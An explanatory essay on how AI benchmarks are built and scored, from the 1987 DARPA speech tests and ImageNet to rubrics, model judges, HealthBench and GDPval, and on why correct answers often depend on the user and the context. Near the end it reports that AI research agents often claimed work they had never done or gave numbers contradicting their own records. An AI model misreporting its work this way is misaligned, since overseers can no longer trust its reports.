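# AI benchmarks and the problem of choosing what to test when the right output depends on the user and the context

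## What a benchmark fixes before a model is tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's outputs on them. Each item is one question or task, and many come with a reference answer, the output that the benchmark's author recorded as correct. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, judges the model's output, often by comparing it with the reference answer. The item scores are then combined into one number, usually an average. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by these numbers, though some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release and advertise a model. Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. The European Union's AI Act relies on them to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can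 We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

People usually treat a benchmark score as a sign of some wider ability and seldom care about the items themselves. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school word problems that people use to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept that people say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined the concept they aimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for concepts like "harmlessness".

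### From prompt to average score

A simple benchmark might have three items. One is the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference answer. The model receives the question as its prompt, and a program records 1 if the model's output is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. This method is called exact matching. Even for this question, the benchmark's author must decide whether to accept a full sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", which exact matching would score 0.

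In the coding item, the model must write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. Many different programs can do this, so instead of a single reference text, the author stores a few lists with the number the function should return for each. A checking program runs the model's code on those lists, and the model scores 1 if every result matches and 0 otherwise. The prompt doesn't specify how to treat repeated numbers, so for the list 7, 7, 4, some programmers would return 7 and others 4. If the stored lists include one like this, the author has chosen one reading, and a model whose code follows the other reading fails.

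The last item, "Is coffee good for you?", comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how graders judge answers to vague requests. Suppose the benchmark's author records "Yes, in moderation" as the reference answer, and a lenient grader accepts anything to that effect. Model A writes about antioxidants and mental alertness, and gets 1. Model B says the answer depends on the user's health and asks about high blood pressure, and gets 0. If both models got the other two items right, A averages 100% and B averages 67%, so A ranks first. Had the reference answer been "It depends on your health", the same responses would have received the opposite scores. Malaviya and colleagues note that an answer like A's would be unacceptable to users with certain health conditions.

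A benchmark score is the average of s(f(x), y) over all the items, where x is the prompt, f(x) is the model's output, y is the reference answer, and s is the scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the same formula with errors in place of points. The formula allows one y for each x and has no term for the user context, meaning the facts about the user and their purpose that change how useful or safe an answer is. A good answer to "Is coffee good for me?" depends on that context. The benchmark designer can write the missing facts into the prompt ("I have high blood pressure. Is coffee good for me?"), use one reference answer for all users, or drop the item.

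Benchmark authors can easily leave out questions whose right answer depends on the user or the context without noticing. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used only exact matching. An author who plans to score that way will naturally look for questions with one short answer.

Before any model runs, the benchmark's author has decided which items to include, what information each one contains, what counts as a good output, who or what grades it, and how to weight and average the results. A benchmark run may be fully automatic, but as Eriksson and colleagues stress, people have defined the tasks, data and metrics beforehand. Each of these decisions can favour some users over others. Equal weights in the three-item test, for instance, count health advice as much as a fact anyone could look up,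 which suits a person who wants help with quizzes better than it suits a heart patient.

### Speech in 1987, images in 2012, and models for everything

Researchers shared test data as early as 1959, when Bill Highleyman, who was writing a thesis on handwriting recognition, sent a dataset to colleagues by mail. The modern practice grew out of a speech-recognition contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held in 1987. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, tell the story from interviews and archives. Speech recognition had a poor reputation with funders, and a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed paying for something the agency could count: the share of words that a system transcribed correctly from recordings it had not met before. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered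 a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words probably lie behind which sounds. BBN won narrowly, and in a larger contest the next year the statistical method won easily. (Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) has this result helping to bring on the "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Koch and Peterson have it the other way round, with DARPA turning to benchmarks because the slump had already begun, and theirs is the more detailed account.)

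*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) shows how much the organisers had to decide before they could count correct words. They had planned to use 1,200 test sentences for each type of system but cut the number to 100, partly to save processing time. For systems meant to cope with unfamiliar voices, seven men and three women read ten sentences each. Nine of the speakers were listed as white and nine as having a university degree, with one entry left open in each category. A system that did badly with other kinds of speaker could have scored well. All the test sentences came from a list of 2,200 written by BBN, one of the two contestants. Both teams had the full list, and Pallett recorded that some of the grammars used in the test had been adapted to it.

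The scoring rules needed similar care. "Hong Kong" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. A sentence counted as correct only if every word in it was right. The sentences for the ten speakers averaged 8.36 words, so a system that got 90% of words right would get only about 41% of sentences right if its mistakes fell at random (0.9 to the power of 8.36). A commander dictating orders might care about the sentence score, and someone searching an archive of recordings for a keyword about the word score. In March 1987 each contractor could use its own scoring software, but by 1989 the government's standards agency, NIST, had developed a uniform scoring procedure.

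ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web, did for images what the DARPA contest had done for speech, on a far larger scale. In its annual competition, programs had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and much of the field switched to neural networks soon afterwards. ImageNet's scoring rule also contained a compromise. Each photograph had one label, although about a fifth could plausibly have had several, so the organisers let each program make five guesses and counted it right if the label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule could produce odd results. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earn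 nothing, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

The systems of 1987 and 2012 each did one job, and their tests resembled that job. A current language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra will attempt nearly any typed request, so a benchmark's designer has to pick a few hundred or a few thousand items out of everything people might ask. The tests now range from expertise in a single field to "general intelligence", and Quanta Magazine describes new ones being created and solved "with clockwork regularity". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, while exam questions and invented puzzles were much more common.

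### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that a benchmark cannot measure general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Grover walks through a carrot room and a hall of tall things, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

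"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that benchmark scores cannot stand for general abilities such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding", although researchers treat a few benchmarks as measures of them. Any dataset is finite, and particular people put it together at a particular time from whatever they had to hand. A general ability is supposed to hold across settings that nobody has listed. A bigger dataset wouldn't help, because it would have the same limits.

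They support this with the histories of two benchmarks. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, against 1% from China and 1.2% from India, and Hindi search terms would have turned up very different pictures of a "wedding" or of "spice". GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English-language tasks from 2018. Its developers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then removed those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. These are sensible practical reasons, but they have little to do with a theory of what understanding language involves. Even so, when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

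A poll of a thousand voters can represent a whole country because the pollster knows who the voters are and can sample them at random. Nobody has a list of all the occasions on which a person might need language understood, so a benchmark can't sample from them in the same way. The problem is this missing list, not the benchmark's finite size alone. Even where authors could define a narrower range of tasks, random sampling is rare. Bean and colleagues found it in 17.1% of benchmarks. Raji and colleagues seem right on this point, and their objection applies just as much now that the models themselves are general.

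Benchmarks can still have a more modest use, and Raji and colleagues themselves recommend tests of "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". Freiesleben and Zezulka set out four steps for this: to state exactly what one wants to conclude from the score, to list the conditions under which the conclusion would follow, to look for evidence for and against those conditions, and to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The least ambitious conclusion is that a model would do about as well on fresh items of the same kind. For that, the test items must have had no influence on the model, they must be independent draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. To draw a conclusion about a broader skill, one must also show that the items represent the skill and that the scoring rule reflects success at it.

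ImageNet is their worked example. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, so the published error rates could not be assumed to hold for other images. However, the models ranked in the same order, and that order also held on several other image collections. ImageNet scores were therefore a fairly good basis for inferring that one model classifies images better than another, but a bad basis for inferring that a model makes 4% errors at recognising images in general. The DARPA contest supports a similar reading. Its hundred sentences could not establish that a machine understood speech, but together with the following year's rematch, they helped settle whether rules or statistics transcribed it better, which years of argument had not done.

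Freiesleben and Zezulka set further conditions for using benchmark scores to choose a model for actual use. The way one decides from the scores has to reflect the value of the outcome and be fair to different groups of people. The capital-city question causes no difficulty, since practically everyone who asks it wants the answer "Paris". With the coffee question, a healthy student may be content with model A's cheerful summary, but a user with high blood pressure would be better off with model B, whichever ranks higher on the leaderboard.

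## Why many requests have no single right answer, and how answers are graded anyway

A request can have several good answers for four quite different reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

The coffee question is a case of missing information. So is "How much ibuprofen can I take?" from a user who doesn't mention their age, kidney function or other medicines. A pharmacist who knew those facts could usually give a definite answer, but a healthy adult and a child would get different ones.

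Sometimes the wording itself allows two readings. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of someone who asks a friend if everything is OK and hears "I'm just mad at my agent". The reply could mean yes or no, and only the friend can settle which. The request for the "second-largest number" in the list 7, 7, 4 was ambiguous in the same way, since the answer could be 7 or 4.

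Other answers depend on values or taste. Two residents may agree about how banning cars from the city centre would affect traffic, air and shops, and still disagree about whether to do it. One cares most about clean air, and the other about getting to work. Clarifying the question won't resolve their disagreement. Plank's example of such a question is "Is this comment toxic?"

Lastly, there may be many equally good ways to do the task. Mathematicians have published hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. A student who asks for one has given all the necessary information, and nobody disputes which proofs are valid, yet two equally good answers may share hardly a sentence.

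Everyday requests often mix these causes. "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" includes no details about the sister, and what makes a good toast depends on the family's sense of humour. Even if the user had described both, there would be thousands of good toasts.

### From one answer to a set of acceptable answers

The scoring formula s(f(x), y) assumes that each prompt x has exactly one right answer, y. Most everyday requests are better described by a set of acceptable answers, A(x, u, p), which depends on the user u and the purpose p as well as the prompt. The model succeeds if its output f(x) is in that set.

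Pythagoras' theorem has an enormous number of valid proofs, but the set of valid proofs is nearly the same for every user. The ibuprofen question may have only one correct dose for each user, which can be phrased in various ways, but that dose differs between users. For the car ban, the right answers can differ even between two users in identical circumstances.

A benchmark with one reference answer can fail an acceptable output because its author recorded a different acceptable answer. It can also pass an output that matches the reference but is wrong for a particular user, such as an adult dose for a child. Recording more reference answers reduces wrongful failures but increases wrongful passes, because each added answer is wrong for some users. To prevent wrongful passes, the grader needs some information about the user and the context.

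*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree. The paper calls the set of all reasonable answers to a prompt x its Overton window, W(x), after the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Because W(x) depends only on the prompt, it can include answers that are wrong for the person asking. For example, "Yes, in moderation" is a reasonable answer to a question about drinking coffee, but it is bad advice for some heart patients.

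### Covering the range of views, following one, or matching a population

Sorensen and colleagues propose three possible targets for a model when users disagree about what a good answer is. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults think 16-year-olds should have the vote and 70% think they shouldn't. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable views, which here means both sides with their reasons. A model with steerable pluralism takes whichever view the user or developer has chosen and answers faithfully from it. A model with distributional pluralism matches the population's spread of views, so over many runs of the same question it says they should about 30% of the time.

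Each kind of pluralism needs its own test. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, dropping those with too little support, and checking how many of the rest appear in the model's output. For steerable pluralism, people or a model trained for the purpose rate how faithfully an output reflects the chosen view. For distributional pluralism, the tester measures the statistical distance between the model's spread of answers and a survey's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used benchmarks of this last type.

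A model can't meet all three targets with the same output. One that always sets out both sides of the voting question never gives a plain yes, so it can't match the survey. The tester has to choose a target, and should base that choice on how the model will be used. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher testing a survey before sending it to real people. It would be a poor standard for advice, because a patient, for example, doesn't want a treatment picked at random in proportion to its popularity. Sorensen and colleagues point out that common opinions would come up often even when they are harmful, and that nobody has said which population a general chatbot should match.

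A different weakness of Overton pluralism is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. If they count too many as reasonable, the model will present a fringe view as one side of a balanced debate. Steerable pluralism can lead to stereotypes when the categories are broad. For example, a model told to answer "as a Catholic" may attribute one opinion to a billion people. Still, steering is the closest of the three to what the coffee drinker needs, and *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalisation as a form of it.

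Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that the usual training to make models helpful and safe narrows the range of answers they give. Developers can instead train for a wider range. An earlier system combined several models, each representing a community, and used another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to produce a range of views directly.

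### When labellers disagree and nobody has made a mistake

Many benchmarks get their reference answers from people who label items, for instance by marking comments as toxic or not. Several people label each item, and the majority's choice becomes the "gold label". This works well for questions like "Does this image contain a bird?", but Plank argues that it discards information for many others. She calls plausible differences between careful labellers "human label variation" rather than "disagreement", which implies that at least one side must be wrong. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. In an earlier study that she cites, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

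The size of a split between labellers helps a tester tell variation from error. Suppose ten people label a comment, and each has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one of two labels by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance that four or more people choose wrongly is about one in a thousand, so many six-to-four splits in a benchmark must have some other cause. That cause may be confusing instructions rather than a real difference of view, so it helps to collect more than the labels. Plank recommends publishing each person's labels separately, with information about their background where this is responsible, and describes projects in which labellers flagged their uncertainty or explained their choices. An explanation like "I didn't see the second sentence" points to an error.

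Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, present a statistical model that divides the variation in labels among the difficulty of the item, the bias of the labeller, passing noise, and "relational alignment", which allows for real differences of view. Their method also includes a diagnostic for whether a task fits the assumption of one shared truth or of a truth that varies between people. The method helps separate errors from signal, a problem that Plank complained in 2022 researchers had largely overlooked.

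Once testers have the separate labels, they can score models against the whole spread. If six out of ten people call a comment toxic, one model might give "toxic" a probability of 60% and another 99%. Both match the gold label, so both get full marks for accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises a model for putting low probability on labels that people chose. On this measure, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 1.85 because it was far too sure. Plank found it striking that most papers on learning from disagreement still tested their methods against single gold labels.

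Experts disagree too. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. A benchmark that used one committee's verdicts as reference answers would partly test how well a model could guess that committee's particular preferences.

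### Exact matching and program checks

Exact matching assumes that a question has only one acceptable answer, or a few, once the program has ignored capitals and punctuation. Benchmark designers often ensure this by making the question multiple choice, with A, B, C and D as the only possible answers. Grading then costs almost nothing, and everyone who grades the same outputs gets the same scores. But exact matching marks good answers wrong if their wording is unexpected, and a correct multiple-choice answer may be luck, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The format can also affect which model scores higher.

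A program check tests what an output does. The grader can run code, as in the second-largest-number item, or inspect a database after the model has finished working in it. Any output that meets the conditions the author thought to write down passes, so this method works well for tasks with many good solutions. A proof checker, for example, will accept any valid proof written in its language, including one that no human has thought of.

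An automatic check can pass bad work if its author forgot to test for something. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks. In one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38%. A checker that only compares the final database with the expected one will pass an agent that does nothing whenever the database should stay unchanged, for example when the agent should refuse a refund that the rules don't allow.

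A benchmark score can depend as much on the test's set-up as on how answers are checked. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two results for the same model on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, recorded 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement. A reader who sees only "99.9%" can't tell how much of the score is due to the model alone.

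### Rubrics: the case of HealthBench

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an output. It suits long answers that can't be checked against a reference, but for which an expert could say what a good answer should include. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known medical example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the conversations came from language models. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met.

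A rubric for the coffee question might give 5 points for mentioning blood pressure, 3 points for a sensible daily limit, and minus 6 for telling the user to stop taking prescribed medicine. If the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, an answer that does all three gets 2 out of 8, or 25%, and an answer that does none gets 0. The answer with the dangerous advice therefore ranks higher, unless the rubric's author makes the penalty bigger. Choosing the points means judging how much helpfulness makes up for how much harm.

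HealthBench lets an answer make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. *ClinConsensus*, which tests models on 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, is stricter. It gives no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria, and the version it describes sets the threshold at ten. A hospital screening out inadequate answers might prefer the threshold, while a developer looking for small improvements would learn more from HealthBench's rule.

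Criteria can also penalise content that an answer should leave out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid. Most of the criteria were specific to a single conversation. This gives rubrics an advantage over a general standard of quality, because a physician who sees that the user has left out something important can give points for asking about it.

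Paying physicians to grade every answer by every new model would be too expensive, so HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, as its grader. HealthBench's developers checked this grader on 29,511 responses for which physicians had already judged whether the answer met a shared criterion, using 60,896 physician grades. They measured agreement by macro-F1, in which 1 is perfect. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reported 0.707 on a sample of the same data.

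*MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical language models, calculated that the physicians scored only 0.672 against each other, compared with the 0.71 above. A newer model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698. By this measure, a model grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. This is reassuring about the grader, but it leaves some doubt about the standard, because even trained doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets the same written criterion.

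*MeditronFO* also graded a model for which OpenAI had published its own HealthBench scores. Its grader and OpenAI's gave different results, and the size of the gap depended on the type of criterion, so no fixed correction would make the scores match. HealthBench scores from different graders aren't comparable, even when the questions, rubrics and answers are identical.

Rubrics can be used to grade research, where there is no known answer to compare with. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for a follow-up to an existing paper, and listed conditions that any good attempt must meet. Nine leading AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Such a rubric is more useful for identifying bad papers than great ones, since a paper could meet every condition and still be dull, or fail one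 because it had found a better question.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades outputs. It usually receives the prompt and one or two outputs, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric. It can interpret free text, which a simple checking program can't, and it costs far less than a professional. Its standard comes partly from its instructions and partly from preferences learned in training. A rubric like HealthBench's limits the influence of those preferences by dividing the grading into a series of yes-or-no decisions, while an instruction like "choose the better answer" leaves the standard nearly all to them.

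Model judges also make mistakes. The audit that Caban reports found that some got their arithmetic wrong. Judges that compare two outputs can favour one because of its position, so careful testers shuffle the order. Judges may also prefer outputs from models made by the same company as the judge.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges can tell which of two answers better fits a particular user. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. One answer in each pair was written to address what the user wanted, according to a list of that user's needs, and the other was written to miss it. People rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, but on a five-point scale for fit to the user, the first kind averaged above 4.8 and the second below 1.5. The best judge, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, picked the better-fitting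 answer at most 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the main test, however, the judges didn't see the user's profile, yet they did better than one would expect. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal needs partly overlap with what most people like. Another possible explanation is that, in their own ratings, the poorly fitting answers also scored between 0.4 and 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, so a judge could have chosen correctly quite often without knowing who the user was. Adding the profile isn't a reliable remedy. It made standard reward models (models trained to give an answer a quality score) do worse, because their training had never included such information.

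Testers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example it would be 0. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no statistic of this kind. Even a high kappa shows only that graders are consistent with each other. A shared preference for long answers, for example, would raise their agreement without making their grades more accurate.

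### Comparing two outputs: the case of GDPval

Graders often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to give either a mark out of ten. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees the request and two outputs, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Each output is therefore judged by what the grader values and by how good the other output is.

The most prominent benchmark of this type is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests professional work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work, 44 in all, from nurses to film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and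 a finished product made by a professional. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's without being told which was which. A single comparison took over an hour. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, so there were nine comparisons per task for each model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

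In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A user who needs correct sums and a user who needs an attractive presentation might reasonably choose different models, but the win rate combines both qualities into one number. The graders chose how much each quality counted in each comparison, and nobody recorded those weights. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its layout, keep things short and review its work carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

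Agreement between the professional graders averaged 71% in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, who scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Two graders choosing between win and loss by coin toss would average 50%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 reached 66% agreement with the professionals but did worse on strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure, arguing that the usual statistics are less suited to an ordered scale of win, tie and loss. However, Krippendorff's alpha, one of the statistics they name, has a version for ordered scales, which Caban recommends for this purpose.

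A win rate also treats every loss alike, though an employer would care a great deal about the difference between a slightly weaker report and a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new experts thought the model's work was better than the human's.

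Scores had risen a lot by April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted. The tasks are easier to interpret than a lot of real work, though. Professionals rated 89% of them as well specified, and each is a single request with no chance to ask questions. When the testers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse.

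Other groups have since changed the grader or the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, reran GDPval with a model judge that receives a rubric as well as both products. In a check with three judges, any two agreed in 72% to 77% of cases, so part of a model's score still depends on which judge the tester uses.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think the choice of tasks was wrong. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay off, such as chip design and trading, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark. An investor might well prefer this benchmark, but someone running a city housing office would learn more from GDPval.

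### Is AI falling behind on work that is hard to check?

AI's clearest successes have come on tasks whose answers can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Readers can accept such results without trusting a grader's taste. Automatic checks also help developers improve models by letting them run millions of attempts and keep what works.

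Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between this kind of performance and performance on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan. It gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested promising ideas on tiny datasets, given up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent.

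The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and repeating one with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. The agents' use of feedback suggests that grading wasn't the main obstacle. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers made many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. In Welleck's test, too, the most common faults were ones that a reviewer could object to without refined scientific taste. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

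Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. Rising GDPval scores also support Todd's view.

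Both views could be right, since a gap can widen while performance improves on both sides of it. The evidence for continued progress on open-ended work seems strong, but it is much harder to establish whether the gap is growing, because the scores have no common scale. FrontierMath's 98% is the share of problems solved, while GDPval's 84.9% is the share of comparisons in which a professional judged a model's work to be at least as good as another professional's. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win half of the untied comparisons, so a score in the eighties is beyond parity, but nobody knows how to convert that score into a share of FrontierMath problems solved.

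## How the user's situation changes what an answer is worth

A set of acceptable answers sorts outputs into good and bad, but many answers are better for some people than for others. We can capture these degrees by giving each answer a the value v(a, u, p), where u is again the user and p the purpose. Purpose matters even when the user stays the same. A healthy nurse asking about her own coffee can make do with a cheerful reply, but if she is writing a leaflet for a heart clinic, she needs the warnings.

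A single score for an answer is in effect an average of this value over some mix of users and purposes:

score(a) = Σ w(u, p) × v(a, u, p)

Each weight w(u, p) is the share of the mix made up of user u with purpose p, so the weights add up to 1. Benchmark authors often leave the weights unstated, but grading always implies some weights. A grader who sees only a question and an answer has to imagine who is asking. If the grader always imagines a healthy adult, healthy adults have a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0.

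### How many coffee drinkers have high blood pressure?

This example uses invented values for two answers to the question "Is coffee good for you?" The general answer praises coffee, and the cautious answer explains who should limit it.

| | Healthy user | User with high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| General answer | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cautious answer | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If a share h of users has high blood pressure, the general answer is worth 0.9 − 0.7h on average and the cautious one 0.7 + 0.1h. The general answer is therefore worth more when h is below 0.25, and the cautious one when h is above it. A tester who has students in mind will rank the general answer higher, and one who has pensioners in mind will rank the cautious answer higher, even if both judge correctly what each answer is worth to each user.

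When exactly 25% of users have high blood pressure, both answers average 0.725 and would tie on a leaderboard. A model told which users have high blood pressure could give each user the better answer, which would raise the average by 0.15 to 0.875 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8). The gain is smaller when most users are of one kind. If only 5% have high blood pressure, it is 0.03, because the general answer already suits nearly everyone.

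Averaging across users is also a choice. Someone who cares most about the worst-served user would instead compare the answers' lowest values, 0.2 and 0.7, and pick the cautious answer whatever the mix of users.

### What a leaderboard rewards and what a practitioner needs

People who choose models for a product have different preferences. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) described this problem using the economic concept of utility, the benefit that a consumer gets from a good. They treated both the leaderboard and the practitioner (someone who uses language models in their work) as consumers of models. They acknowledge that this is an unorthodox view of a leaderboard, but it lets them compare the two directly. If a leaderboard were a perfect stand-in for a practitioner, the two would have the same utility function.

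"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" identifies three differences between a model's value on a leaderboard and its value to a practitioner. One is that a leaderboard rewards only rank, so a more accurate model adds nothing unless it overtakes another, while a practitioner can benefit from any improvement. In the paper's example, a very simple model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network gets 81%, and the leader gets 92%. Some practitioners would be glad of a small, cheap model at about 85%, but building one would do little for a developer's leaderboard standing.

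Leaderboard rankings also don't account for the computing resources a model needs to make predictions. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of the original's language understanding. Many companies would accept that trade-off, even though it lowers a model's place in a ranking by accuracy. Nor does a model rank higher for handling unusual inputs well, or for working equally well for all groups of people, unless the test data happen to cover this.

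The contrast over rank seems overstated. A hospital that needs 95% accuracy gets no benefit from an improvement from 80% to 85%, so a practitioner's utility can also rise in steps. The points about cost and robustness don't depend on that contrast.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require submitters to report each model's size, speed and energy use, and to let users re-rank the models by choosing how much each measure counts. For a group with a shared aim, such as makers of multiplayer games, one could estimate these weights by asking members what they would pay to cut a delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer the weights from the models members already use.

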